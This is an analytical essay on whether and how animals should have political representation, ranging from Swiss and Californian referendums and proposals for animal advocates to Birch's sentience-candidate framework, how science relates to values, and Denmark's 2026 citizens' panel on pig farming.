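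The Swiss act of 1978 led to regulations that ended battery cages for hens by 1992, long before California did the same. Swiss law also already limited a farm to 18,000 laying hens when voters rejected the 2022 proposal. Swiss voters were refusing to add to strict rules, while Californians were replacing much weaker ones. The different results therefore don't show that Californians care more about animals than the Swiss do.

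The results also seem to depend on who would bear the burden. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the pig farmers affected by Proposition 12 had no vote on it. Basel-Stadt, a city canton with hardly any farms, was the only Swiss canton to support the 2022 proposal. Sonoma County, which has many farms, overwhelmingly rejected a ban on the largest ones, while voters in Berkeley, a nearby city with none, approved a similar ban the same day. The Swiss vote of 1893 shows that a majority can protect animals while treating some people unjustly. The ban on slaughter without stunning put its burden on Jews, a small minority, and some of its supporters campaigned with open antisemitism.

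Voters also impose costs on themselves. California had a large egg industry in 2008, yet its voters passed that year's measure by a wide margin. Few of them were buying eggs that met the new standard. At the time, hens kept without cages laid fewer than one in ten American eggs. Paying extra for better eggs helps only a few hens, but a new standard helps millions, and voters know that everyone else will pay too. People's purchases may therefore understate the standards they would accept as law.

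These votes are not a fair sample of public opinion, because campaigners choose the proposals and have good reason to choose ones that can win. None was mainly about crabs, octopuses or insects. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that majorities simply neglect animals. Voters have repeatedly improved conditions for farm animals, but have usually refused to close farms or give up a use of animals altogether.

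Birch's complaint is mainly about political parties, and the record partly supports him. American federal law sets no standards for how farmers house hens or pigs, and voters in several states have set their own. This is a good reason to take such questions out of party politics, but a state can do that with a direct vote as well as with a panel. Parties also don't always neglect the harder cases. Since March 2018, Swiss rules have required cooks to stun lobsters before killing them. The government introduced this requirement by ordinance, without a citizens' panel or a referendum.

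Switzerland has some of the strictest animal welfare laws in the world, but in 2010 its voters rejected an enforcement proposal by more than two to one. It would have given animals a lawyer in cruelty cases, where the accused already had a right to one.

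## The case for giving animals their own representatives

Supporters of the Swiss proposal of 2010 thought an animal in a cruelty case needed a lawyer whose only job was to argue its side. Some political theorists would extend this idea from the courts to politics. People get meat, medicines and entertainment from animals, and the animals lose their freedom or their lives. Nobody would let one party to a dispute write the ruling. On this view, a citizens' panel has the same defect as a parliament or a committee of experts, because all its members belong to the side that benefits.

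### A say for everyone affected

The argument usually starts from the principle of affected interests. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's version, everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to participate in that government. Taken literally, this covers far too many people. The philosopher Robert Goodin remarked that it would seem to give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided everywhere".

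Pablo Magaña, a philosopher who works on the political inclusion of animals, points out that a weaker version avoids this result. A government can satisfy it by setting up institutions that represent the interests of those affected, without giving them votes. López-Guerra, a critic of the stronger versions, opposes votes for non-residents but has some sympathy for letting countries send representatives to one another's parliaments, where they could speak but not vote. Human advocates could speak for animals in the same way.

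The principle cannot be morally neutral, because somebody must first decide which interests count. Magaña argues that the interest of mammals in avoiding pain is enough to include them, and that people can accept this without a full theory of animal rights. He leaves open what to do about animals whose interests are in reasonable doubt. A crab has an interest in avoiding pain only if it is sentient, so for crabs the principle needs a precautionary addition, such as a rule that every sentience candidate gets an advocate.

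In Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon's *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (2021), a three-way discussion, the legal scholar Janneke Vink argues that animals can count among "the people" even though they can't take part in politics. She separates the people a government rules from the people who control it. Young children belong only to the first group, yet a democracy still owes them consideration, and Vink thinks it owes the same to sentient animals living on its territory. Her test of legitimacy includes animals because laws affect them, whereas Lafont's left them out because they don't obey laws.

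### Trustees chosen by a citizens' assembly

In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane proposed that some representatives should have only animals as constituents. He expects legislators who also represent humans to neglect animals, because politics has always excluded animals and because animals can't take part in it or hold legislators to account.

These representatives would be trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for the animals. They would train in what Cochrane calls "good listening" and have to spend time with the animals they represent. They would also face periodic elections, in which only humans can vote. Cochrane suggests holding these elections in citizens' assemblies, where members would question the candidates, examine evidence of their performance and discuss who would serve the animals best.

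Citizens on Birch's panel would decide what restaurants should do for crabs, while citizens in Cochrane's assembly would choose somebody to argue for the crabs when legislators decide. Cochrane hopes deliberation would help the assembly's members overcome their self-interest. But if it can do that, it should also help citizens judge precautions fairly, and animals would have less need of representatives.

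Cochrane could reply that people are often fairer when they choose a judge than when they judge their own case. A divorcing couple may agree on a mediator even if neither could divide the house fairly. This reply is reasonable, but it works less well when everyone can predict what the mediator will say. For example, members who like cheap eggs would easily recognise a candidate who wanted to close the egg farms.

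In Cochrane's design, a set of entrenched "sentient rights" would also limit what anyone could decide. He broadly agrees that animal rights require an end to industrial animal farming. His representatives would therefore work in a system that had already settled much of what Birch wants a panel to discuss.

Cochrane would give wild animals representatives, unlike the political theorist Kimberly Smith, who would represent only domesticated ones. He argues that people and wild animals depend on each other in many ways, such as through fishing and pollination. The crabs that British boats land are wild, so they would have no representative under Smith's proposal.

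### Citizens, neighbours and foreign nations

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, two Canadian philosophers, think animals need more than somebody to look after their interests. They divide animals into three political groups, which Donaldson explains in *Where politics fails*:

- **Domesticated animals** are fellow citizens. They belong to the societies that their labour helped to build, and they have a right to help shape the rules.
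- **Wild animals** that avoid people form sovereign communities, which other nations should not colonise.
- **Liminal animals**, such as city foxes and raccoons, live among people without being close to them. They are neighbours with whom people should negotiate fair terms, though people may keep them out of their homes.

Donaldson's example of a sovereign community is J-pod, a group of orca families off the coast of British Columbia and Washington State. The orcas would have what she describes as, in effect, a veto over boat traffic, fishing and pollution in their waters. She wants each council, ministry and union to answer to the animals its decisions affect, and she opposes creating one body to represent all animals.

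In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026) contrast politics on behalf of animals with politics by animals, and ask whether animals have a right to the second. Donaldson compares ruling on behalf of animals to men once claiming to govern for women, and empires for the peoples they colonised. Vink replies that a dog choosing one walk over another is exercising agency but not engaging in politics. She likens treating such choices as political to admitting someone to law school for being a great cook. Donaldson answers that Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat was political because the law controlled where she could sit.

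Donaldson is right that animals' choices are evidence of how they want to live, but a choice between two conditions isn't an opinion about a law. When a hermit crab abandons its shell after a strong electric shock, its choice is evidence about the shock, but not about how much a fisherman should pay to prevent one. People have to weigh the shock against the cost of preventing it, and they also have to work out when the orcas have used their veto.

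Learning what animals prefer is also harder at a larger scale. The keepers of a farm sanctuary can watch where each sheep prefers to sleep, but a minister responsible for crab fishing can't learn what the crabs prefer in this way. A contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals* asks whether such small communities can serve as a model for a nation-state, and finds Donaldson and Kymlicka ambivalent.

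Animals' representatives would often reject the question that Birch puts to his panels. Donaldson says justice requires people to stop breeding, exploiting and killing animals for human ends. On that view, octopus farms shouldn't exist, but a panel asked to find proportionate precautions for one would be discussing how to run it.

### Can people deliberate for animals?

Goodin proposed a less radical solution, "empathetic imagining", in which people who deliberate imagine the interests of those who can't be present and take them into account. Deliberation may encourage this, because people who argue in public have to appeal to what is right or good for everyone. This requirement should favour animals, since the people who defend them seldom profit from doing so.

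Robert Garner argues in *Animal Rights and the Deliberative Turn in Democratic Theory* (2016) that this contrast between selfish users of animals and their unselfish defenders is too simple. Drug companies profit from animal experiments, but if the experiments lead to better medicines, the public benefits too. A panel could therefore set aside every private interest and still sacrifice the animals for the general good of humans.

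The political theorist Robyn Eckersley worried about such cases, and Garner discusses two of her remedies, which are to protect animals in the constitution and to include guardians in the discussion who represent animals even where their interests clash with those of humans. In *Deliberative Democracy in Action*, Garner adds that when only human interests have a place in the process, animals' interests count only if some human insists on them. He thinks this explains why the real forums he studied usually treated animal questions as matters of human concern, such as public health.

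It isn't obvious who should be a guardian. Many animal rights campaigners want to end all use of animals, and Garner expects them to reject the compromises that deliberation usually produces, or to refuse to take part at all. He also thinks some activists are too sure that anyone who disagrees is greedy or thoughtless. But a guardian who compromises readily may agree to slightly larger cages for hens to be reasonable, even though the hens are the ones who have to live in them.

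Adenitire's complaint about a "lowest-common-denominator" standard can be understood in the same way. Birch looks for principles that people of very different outlooks can accept, without requiring that animals or their advocates accept them. A hen's advocate would be unlikely to agree that a use of hens is defensible just because one permissive ethical view allows it. Adenitire says an approach based on rights would protect animals more robustly, but concedes that it is less likely to be adopted. That is a large concession, since rights that no legislature adopts would not protect any animals. It suggests that campaigners should treat Birch's shared principles as a minimum and keep arguing for more.

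### An invitation that the panel can refuse

Birch credits Cochrane with inspiring co-option, which lets a panel add members to speak for badly affected groups. A panel could use this power to represent animals and, in future, AI systems, but it would not have to.

Birch admits that leaving the choice to the panel is still somewhat anthropocentric, because the original members represent only humans. But for the sake of public trust, he would rather people chose an expansion than had one forced on them. "We start from where we are", he writes, meaning a society of humans with many different values who are trying to decide how to live.

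*Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy* (Cochrane, 2026) gives Birch some support. Any political community that includes animals will impose burdens on its human members, and it can't last unless they accept its authority. Cochrane worries that the burdens would fall hardest on rural, coastal and Indigenous communities, who depend most on the land and the sea. A fishing village would have an understandable grievance if it lost its income after a vote by crab advocates it had no part in choosing.

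But Cochrane also argues that institutions shape people's attitudes as well as reflect them. If an advocate for animals sat on every panel, people might come to find this normal, much as they now take it for granted that a child in a custody case can have a lawyer. So some public acceptance may come after the reform. Animals can't campaign for their own inclusion as women did, but Cochrane notes that children and severely disabled people, whom most people now regard as full members of society, also had to rely on others.

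The main weakness of co-option is that a panel would be most likely to refuse an advocate when its members had the most to lose. Inviting an advocate for lobsters would cost most people very little, but an advocate for chickens might persuade the panel to make most people's meals more expensive. Birch thinks a panel would very probably accept relatives of patients with brain injuries, but he makes no such prediction about advocates for animals.

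Even if people have to make the choice to include animals, Parliament could make it for all panels by passing a law that requires every panel on animal welfare to have an advocate at each table. Birch doesn't want the organisers to impose new members from above, but voters could remove the politicians who passed such a law, unlike the organisers. Such a law seems better than leaving the choice to each panel, at least for the right to speak.

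The right to vote is more difficult. Suppose 15 advocates for chickens join a panel of 150 citizens, one for each table of ten. The citizens vote 80 to 70 against making farmers keep slower-growing breeds. If all 15 advocates vote in favour, the measure passes by 85 to 80. Farmers would say that the panel had been packed, and they would have a point, because the panel's authority comes from its citizens' resemblance to the public, and most of those citizens voted no.

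Advocates who could speak but not vote would avoid this problem. In *Listening beyond the human*, a review of Birch's book, Demir (2026) suggests giving animals' representatives either seats or speaking roles, and warns against trusting the will of the people alone. Speaking roles are less powerful, but they would still ensure that somebody at every table argued for the animals when the discussion turned to costs.

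### Who checks the advocates?

Unlike voters, animals cannot appoint or dismiss a representative. Vink thinks every purely political solution therefore fails, including an ombudsman, reserved seats in parliament and a special committee. Nobody can be sure that the representatives are serving the animals, so consideration of animals remains "too optional". She would write fundamental rights for animals into the constitution, which would bind ministers, legislators and judges.

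Constitutional rights would make animals harder to ignore, but they wouldn't remove the need for advocates. A pig can't go to court, so a person has to decide which case to bring and what to ask for. People would also have to adopt the rights first, and in most countries the constitution is harder to change than ordinary laws. Vink's proposal therefore needs more human agreement than Birch's at the start, but less afterwards.

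*Representing Animals* (2024), a paper by two philosophers working in China, argues more directly against voting on animals' behalf. One of the proposals it criticizes comes from the philosopher Motoarcă, who wants the political parties to jointly appoint a neutral committee of scientific experts to vote for animals on questions that clearly concern them. Motoarcă thinks this is feasible because animals' interests are fairly straightforward. *Representing Animals* replies that if their interests are obvious, no vote is needed, just as people don't vote on whether other people have a right to life, and that a vote would only give opportunists a chance to win. It adds that if the interests are complicated, no representative can claim to know them.

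This dilemma has some force against a committee that votes on whether animals may be tortured, but less against advocates on a citizens' panel. If crabs can suffer, they obviously have an interest in not being boiled alive, but it is much less clear how much a restaurant should have to spend to protect them. An advocate has no special knowledge of the right amount. She is useful mainly because she keeps raising the crabs' interest while others talk about cost.

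Experiments can partly check what advocates say. Anyone who claimed that octopuses don't mind injuries, for example, would have to explain Crook's results. Researchers can also let hens, pigs and fish choose between environments. But no experiment can settle a disagreement about what makes an animal's life good. Donaldson and Kymlicka would mostly leave wild animals to govern themselves. Cochrane objects that this leaves many of them to suffer and die when people could help, and favours intervening where it would work without doing greater harm. Two sincere advocates for the same herd of deer could therefore ask for opposite policies.

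A panel could deal with this by hearing several advocates who disagree, and by asking each which of their claims rest on evidence and which rest on a view about how animals ought to live. This would prevent one charity or school of philosophy from presenting its own opinion as the animals' wishes, though it wouldn't make the advocates accountable to the animals.

### Voice, vote or veto

The proposals differ in who would choose the advocates and how much power they would have. The table also includes an ombudsman, an independent official who would protect animals' interests. The Irish Times' *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?* (2024) lists this as one of four options. Another is to reserve seats in parliament for representatives such as members of an animal rights party.

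| Proposal | Who chooses the advocates? | Do they vote? | Can they block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's co-option | The citizens' panel, if it wants any | Yes, as members of the panel | No |
| Cochrane's trustees | A citizens' assembly, in periodic elections | Yes, in the legislature | No, but entrenched rights limit what the legislature may decide |
| Motoarcă's expert committee | The political parties, by agreement | Yes, on questions that clearly concern animals | Not as a separate power |
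| Ombudsman | Usually the government or parliament | No | Usually not |
| Donaldson and Kymlicka's sovereign wild animals | No single body, because each community needs its own arrangements | Not in human elections | In effect, yes, within the animals' territory |
| Vink's constitutional rights | Whoever may bring a case for an animal | No | Courts could, if someone sues |

A veto would change Birch's procedure the most. No trustee could honestly agree on a crab's behalf to its being caught and eaten, so an advocate with a veto who did her job would end crab fishing and leave the panel nothing to judge. A veto would also give fishing companies a strong reason to try to get a lenient advocate appointed.

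## Can scientific findings be separated from value judgements?

An animal's advocate, whatever her powers, can speak only about animals already on the agenda. In Birch's procedure, experts set that agenda by deciding which beings are sentience candidates, and the citizens' panel has no say in the decision. If the experts' list depends partly on their own values, Birch has only moved the tyranny of expert values to an earlier stage, where fewer people will notice it.

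### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis and they have to decide when it is strong enough to accept. A company has to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient, but it can ship a batch of belt buckles after checking a few for faults. The drug requires stronger evidence because a mistake about it could kill people. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

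The idea can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an animal is sentient, *M* the harm of dismissing it if it is sentient, and *W* the harm of recognising it if it is not. Recognising the animal does less expected harm when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, people should recognise the animal once its sentience is more likely than not. If dismissing a sentient animal is nine times as bad as recognising one that isn't sentient, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is 999 times as bad, to 0.1 per cent. Experiments can help to estimate *p*, but they cannot show how much worse one mistake is than the other. The formula also assumes that people should minimise expected harm, which is one of several attitudes to risk.

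Doctors once set this threshold badly for human beings. *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter* recounts that in the 1980s it was apparently still common, on both sides of the Atlantic, for surgeons to operate on newborn babies without anaesthetic. Anaesthesia has dangers for newborns, so giving it needlessly could also do harm. But the doctors were in effect demanding a great deal of evidence that newborns feel pain before they would guard against the worse mistake of operating on a baby who could feel it. Once scientists looked for the evidence, the practice turned out to be indefensible.

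Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, make the comparison openly for decapods. People farm at least 250 billion of these animals a year and probably catch many more, so wrongly dismissing their sentience could permit immense suffering. Browning and Birch conclude that precautionary reasoning is especially compelling for deciding which animals the law should cover. Like Rudner, they add that the right approach depends on what the answer is for and what is at stake.

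Value judgements also affect individual experiments. By convention, most biologists report an effect only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. This limits false alarms but does much less to prevent missed effects. With eight animals in each of two groups, a standard test will miss a real difference of one standard deviation more than half the time. *Ascribing Sentience*, a paper on how policymakers should use this research, notes that a lack of evidence sometimes means only that the studies were too small. An official who treats "no significant effect" as "no pain" is relying on a convention that was not designed to protect animals.

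### "Realistic" and "irresponsible"

Birch's definition of a sentience candidate includes the phrase "irresponsible to ignore", which is openly moral. It also includes "realistic possibility", which sounds factual but requires someone to decide how small a probability can be and still count as realistic. That decision depends on what would follow from being wrong.

Suppose a group of experts assigns probabilities to the five views of the brain that Birch considers realistic. They give 5 per cent to the view that only primates are sentient, 20 per cent to the view that only mammals are, 35 per cent to the view that sentience requires a neocortex or something equivalent, and 20 per cent to each of the two midbrain views, one limited to vertebrates and one not. Suppose also that an animal is sentient if it meets the requirement of whichever view is correct, and that birds have an equivalent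 of the neocortex but fish and insects do not. The experts think there is a one in four chance that a bee's brain performs the midbrain's function, and a one in forty chance that a fly larva's does. All these numbers are invented. The table shows which animals would reach a panel under different thresholds.

| Animal | Probability of sentience | 50% threshold | 10% threshold | 1% threshold | 0.1% threshold |
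|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hen | 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trout | 40% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult bee | 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fly larva | 0.5% | No | No | No | Yes |

The experts in this example agree on all the science but could still disagree about whether a panel should ever discuss fish. The most lenient column represents a realistic position. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), Jeff Sebo and the philosopher Robert Long argue that a probability of about one in a thousand is enough for moral consideration when the potential harm is severe.

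Real estimates would also have wide margins of error. An expert who puts the probability that bees are sentient at 5 per cent might accept anything from 0.5 to 30 per cent, so a threshold anywhere in that range could include or exclude them. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises the same problem for AI systems, whose sentience is even harder to assess.

Birch sets no numerical threshold, but the formula supports his wish for a low one. Recognising an animal that turns out to feel nothing wastes the money spent on a panel and a week of 150 people's time, which is a small loss compared with the suffering of billions of shrimps. Even with a very low threshold, not every animal would qualify, because Birch also requires enough evidence to design precautions. The larva might therefore not qualify until there is more research.

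But recognition would also expose chefs to accusations of negligence and some farms to licensing, and campaigners would use the list in court and in the press. The more others rely on the list, the more it matters who decided what counts as realistic.

### West's objection and expert elicitation

West (2026), in *Navigating the edge of sentience without a scientific meta-consensus*, uses Birch's own democratic principle to criticise his framework. West argues that if the public should authorise every significant moral judgement in policymaking, unaccountable scientists should not decide which possibilities it would be irresponsible to ignore. Birch made the same complaint about the epidemiologists who advised closing schools.

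The objection also applies to the meta-consensus, from which the list of candidates largely follows. Birch excludes theories outside the five by appealing to the old idea of "moral certainty", without claiming that they are certainly false. Moral certainty means enough confidence to set a theory aside when the practical stakes are grave. So a scientist who endorses this range of theories is judging both how good the evidence is and how good it needs to be. Birch also inferred the range himself, so critics who think it too wide or too narrow have no record of votes or dissents to examine.

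West offers what he calls a friendly amendment, which is to replace the meta-consensus with formal expert elicitation. This is a structured way of collecting expert judgements on questions that the data do not settle. Protocols differ, but a typical one has these steps:

1. The organisers define the question precisely. "Are insects sentient?" might become "What is the probability that adult honeybees can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences?"
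2. They recruit experts from different disciplines and schools of thought, using criteria that they publish.
3. Every expert receives the same summary of the evidence and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
4. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ.
5. Each expert privately revises the estimates.
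6. The organisers combine the answers and publish the result, along with the individual estimates and the reasons for them.

Some protocols also test the experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to the judgements of those who do well. This is harder for sentience, because nobody has confirmed answers to test them against. Organisers could ask experts to predict the results of forthcoming experiments, such as whether injured shrimps will seek out a painkiller. But an expert could predict the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about whether shrimps feel anything.

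West argues that elicitation makes experts' value judgements clear and open to democratic oversight, but it does not remove them. Suppose five experts put the probability that bees are sentient at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is about 17 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, bees are candidates if the organisers use the mean but not if they use the median. The mean gives more influence to the expert with the highest estimate, which suits someone who fears neglecting bees. The choice of experts can matter as much, since a group with many insect biologists may give different answers from one with many neurologists.

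Still, a minister or a journalist could see these choices and object to them, which is hard to do with a consensus inferred from the literature. Somebody also has to set the threshold that determines whether an estimate of 5 per cent makes bees candidates. Once this is a separate question, there is no obvious reason why scientists should answer it.

### Values in the science itself

*Sentience and society*, a commentary on Birch's book in *Mind & Language*, argues more broadly that the framework does not sufficiently account for non-epistemic values in science, meaning moral, political and other values that are not about finding the truth. Such values influence what scientists study and how they describe it before anyone applies a threshold. For example, researchers know much more about pain in octopuses than about pleasure in snails, which reflects what funders and scientists found interesting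 as well as what the animals are like. Even if experts reported honest probabilities for both, snails would still be at a disadvantage because they have been studied less.

The commentary recommends evaluating and managing these values democratically, using strategies from the philosophical literature on values in science. Heather Douglas would limit the role of values. A scientist may ask for less evidence of pain because overlooking it would be terrible, but may not treat how terrible that would be as evidence that the pain exists. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* (2025) explains that Douglas thinks giving values a more direct role at this stage would amount to treating them as evidence. Kevin Elliott stresses transparency, so that readers can see where a scientist's values affected the results and work out what follows from different values. Andrew Schroeder argues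 that scientists advising the public should often use the public's values instead of their own. Others, following Helen Longino, rely on criticism among scientists with different outlooks.

For animal sentience, transparency is the easiest to achieve, and the 2021 review partly achieved it by grading each criterion separately. A reader who thought painkiller studies mattered more than brain anatomy could weight the scores accordingly. Using the public's values is harder, because a biologist classifying an ambiguous twitch in a lobster cannot convene a panel. She could follow a general instruction, such as to report ambiguous cases both ways, but somebody would have to write it before she ran the experiment.

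### Can the framework be neutral?

Birch wants people with very different theories of consciousness to be able to use his framework. In *Walking the Tightrope*, Lakhany (2026) argues that it cannot be neutral between those theories and also guide action. Birch includes biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, in the "zone of reasonable disagreement". Yet plants and single-celled organisms fail his criteria because the right sort of evidence is missing for them, and biopsychists think that evidence is irrelevant. On Lakhany's argument, keeping the criteria means siding against biopsychists on whether the evidence matters, while relaxing them to suit biopsychists would make every living thing a candidate and leave the list unable to guide anyone.

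Birch anticipated part of this in his book, where he replies that a biopsychist can accept that only the five views have enough evidence behind them now, while hoping that evidence for a wider view will turn up. He also points to organ donation. After brain death, doctors may lawfully remove a patient's organs to save other people, even though the patient's heart may still be beating. Courts would not stop them on the grounds that living tissue might be conscious, and Birch thinks the courts are right.

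His reply works for a biopsychist who regards the view as a hypothesis awaiting evidence, but not for one who thinks that being alive is enough evidence of sentience, because no future study of nerves or behaviour would be relevant to that belief. Lakhany is right that the framework takes a side against the second person. But this is only a limited problem for the framework, because any policy on organ donation has to do the same. Birch would do better to drop the claim to neutrality here and say that a public rule needs evidence that people with different theories can check. That is partly a value judgement about how a state should treat its citizens, but most of them would probably accept it.

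*On the edge of science?* (Briffa and Sneddon, 2026) deals more directly with the science, and identifies unresolved problems in defining sentience and making it measurable. If two laboratories measure different things under the same name, a precise estimate of the probability of "sentience" may hide a disagreement about what the word means. This makes the first step of an elicitation the most important one. Briffa and Sneddon still think the book makes a compelling case for continuing to investigate animal sentience.

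### Birch's answers

At the start of December 2026, the journal *Animal Sentience* listed 21 commentaries on Birch (2025), *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, but no reply from Birch. The best evidence of how he would answer West is in the book, where he concedes that judging something to be a candidate is not "a completely value-neutral exercise, nor could it be". He calls it a "mixed" judgement and says there is no sharp line between its scientific and evaluative parts. He still leaves the whole judgement to experts, mainly because he does not want citizens to have to settle scientific disputes.

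That reason is a good one, but it supports leaving only the scientific part to experts. People don't need to understand the central complex of an insect's brain to have a view on whether a 5 per cent chance of suffering justifies a week's discussion.

An earlier exchange with the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins shows why Birch resists a cleaner separation. Dawkins had argued that the science of animal sentience and the politics of animal welfare should stay apart because they need irreconcilably different standards of evidence. Birch (2022), in *Sentience and the science-policy interface*, answered that evidence should meet high quality standards everywhere, including in policy. The quality of evidence is a separate matter from the amount of it. A badly controlled experiment on crabs is no use to a scientist or a minister, but a single well-controlled one may give the minister a reason to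 act even if it leaves the scientist undecided. So experts can apply one standard of quality in every setting without deciding how much good evidence a government should wait for.

Leaving scientists out has a poor record. In *Animal sentience science and policy*, Crump (2022) compares Britain's 2022 Act, which sentience researchers advised on, with the US Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which was written without their advice. Crump finds the British definition of sentient animals much more plausible. The original American law covered hamsters and guinea pigs but not rats or mice, and no credible theory of sentience would separate them that way, wherever the threshold was set.

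### Letting citizens set the threshold

Birch's division therefore needs revision but can be kept. In a revised version, experts would estimate how likely each kind of animal is to be sentient, using elicitation or a similar method, and publish their disagreements. Every few years, a citizens' panel would decide how likely sentience must be before the government has to consider precautions. Experts would then apply that threshold to each kind of animal, and other panels would judge the precautions, as Birch proposes.

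Citizens could not set the threshold well by picking a percentage, since few people have a feel for the difference between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The organisers could instead show them descriptions of evidence with the animals' names removed. One might describe an animal that tends its wounds and learns to avoid danger, but that nobody has tested with painkillers. The members would say whether it would be irresponsible to ignore such an animal, and the organisers would work out which threshold best fitted their answers. Members who like eating prawns would then find it harder to let that sway their answers. Members would also lack information they might want, such as how many of the animals people kill, but this matters less when the threshold decides only whether to hold a discussion.

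The danger is that citizens would set the threshold too high. No panel would ever hear about a suffering animal that the threshold excluded, whereas if experts let in an animal that feels nothing, a later panel could still look at the weak evidence and decide to do nothing. West's democratic principle gives citizens the right to make the first mistake but doesn't make it easier to notice. Birch wants stakeholders to be able to force a panel to consider an option that officials left off its list, and a similar rule could let them force a review of an animal that fell below the threshold. Experts would publish the evidence on, say, penaeid shrimps, and a panel would have to explain in public why it was too weak to discuss.

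## Do citizens' panels favour protection for animals?

Several citizens' panels have considered how people should treat animals whose sentience is hardly in doubt, though none appears to have decided how likely it must be that an animal can suffer before a government should act. Their recommendations give some evidence of whether informed citizens favour protecting animals over keeping meat cheap. The most ambitious of these panels met in Denmark in 2026 to discuss pig farming.

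### Denmark's panel on pig farming

Denmark has about twice as many pigs as people. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space*, farms held 12.3 million pigs at the start of 2026 and had produced 31.8 million the previous year. The industry association, Landbrug & Fødevarer, puts pig exports in 2025 at 36.9 billion kroner (almost €5 billion) and attributes 33,300 jobs directly or indirectly to pigs. In the second quarter of 2025, farmers exported 4.1 million live pigs, nearly all of them piglets for fattening abroad, while Danish slaughterhouses killed 3.3 million.

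The industry has serious welfare problems. Sentient Media's *How Denmark’s ‘Pig Election’ Rewrote Factory Farm Politics* reports that breeding has produced sows that have litters of about 20 piglets but usually only 14 teats. About a fifth of piglets die before weaning. Farmers routinely cut off the survivors' tails because crowded, stressed pigs bite one another. Britta Riis, who runs Animal Protection Denmark, the country's largest animal welfare organisation, says 15 working groups on voluntary reform in 30 years achieved nothing.

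In 2024 a broad majority of the parties in parliament signed an agreement called "Together for the Animals", which provided for a citizens' panel. Jacob Jensen of the liberal party Venstre, the minister responsible for farming when the panel began, hoped it would give "ordinary Danes" a voice. The panel had a wide brief. EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare*, an entry in a European network's list of technology assessment projects, describes it as developing recommendations for the future of animal welfare. Two organisations, We Do Democracy and Democracy X, ran the panel independently of the ministry.

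In autumn 2025 the organisers invited 10,012 randomly chosen adults, and 491 expressed interest. A second lottery picked 36 of them to match the population by age, gender and region, and 31 took part regularly. Between January and April 2026 they met for two full weekends and three online evenings, about 32 hours in all. They heard from scientists, agricultural experts, animal welfare organisations and pig farmers.

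The members then wrote the recommendations themselves. This gave them some protection against expertise laundering, since no official handed them a list of moderate options to choose from. It also meant they had no fixed set of proposals whose costs experts had already worked out.

The animal ethicists Peter Sandøe and Mickey Gjerris and the animal welfare researcher Lene Juul Pedersen, who accompanied the panel, said it had received balanced information. The organisers were more critical of their own work and recommended that future national panels have more time and a broader range of information, and that members be paid. They also wanted more money for making sure that politicians take up the results.

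### What the panel recommended

The panel concluded that Denmark cannot continue with its present kind of pig farming. On 2 September 2026 it presented eight recommendations, divided into 33 measures, to parliament's Environment and Food Committee and to Christian Rabjerg Madsen, the minister for nature and animal welfare. Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizens' assemblies, describes the main ones:

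- **Space:** every pig should have at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 square metres outdoors. New barns would have to comply at once and existing farms by 2040.
- **Daily life:** farmers should meet new requirements on feeding, on materials to keep pigs occupied and on opportunities to root and explore.
- **Sows:** they should have more room around the time of birth, material for building a nest, and no confinement.
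- **Tail docking:** the practice should actually end.
- **Enforcement:** inspectors should visit more often and penalties should be much harsher. Farmers who repeatedly commit serious violations could lose the right to keep animals.
- **Numbers:** Denmark should raise fewer pigs to higher standards. If conventional farming does not change, the panel considers a 95 per cent cut in that part of the industry appropriate.
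- **Exports:** Denmark should stop exporting live pigs, within five years according to Bønløkke (2026), in *Borgerpanel vil skære i griseproduktionen og stoppe eksporten inden fem år*.

The panel also wanted independent research and a large reduction in the damage that pig farming does to the environment.

Some of these demands are more radical than others. European Union law has forbidden routine tail docking for decades, so there the panel was asking the government to enforce an existing rule. The indoor space requirement is twice the EU minimum of 0.65 square metres for a pig close to slaughter weight. The 95 per cent cut would reduce annual production from about 32 million pigs to fewer than 2 million, because nearly all Danish pigs live on conventional farms. But the panel proposed this cut only if farmers keep their present methods.

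The members approved the measures by an average of 97 per cent, or about 30 out of 31 members for a typical measure. They could publish minority opinions, but nobody did. If 31 people chosen purely at random split 30 to 1, we could be fairly confident that more than 80 per cent of an equally informed public would agree with the majority. The panel's small size is therefore not the main reason to doubt its result.

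A better reason is that the members voted on texts they had written together. People who draft a proposal together tend to drop or soften whatever divides them. The approval rate therefore measures their agreement with the final wording, not how many would have chosen 1.3 square metres over, say, one square metre if both had been on the ballot.

### The "pig election"

The panel worked during an intense public argument in Denmark about farm animals. Undercover investigations in 2025 had shown Danes the conditions on pig farms, and a citizens' initiative on animal welfare took 72 hours to collect the 50,000 signatures needed for a parliamentary debate. Animal Protection Denmark, Greenpeace and two other groups formed an "alliance for a pig election". By the general election in March 2026, 53 per cent of voters in a poll said animal welfare would definitely influence their vote. Pollution from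 farms was also a major issue, and 95 per cent wanted urgent action to protect drinking water.

The order of events matters for judging what the panel achieved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The parties agree to hold a citizens' panel |
| January 2026 | The panel begins to meet |
| March 2026 | General election |
| April 2026 | The panel finishes its meetings |
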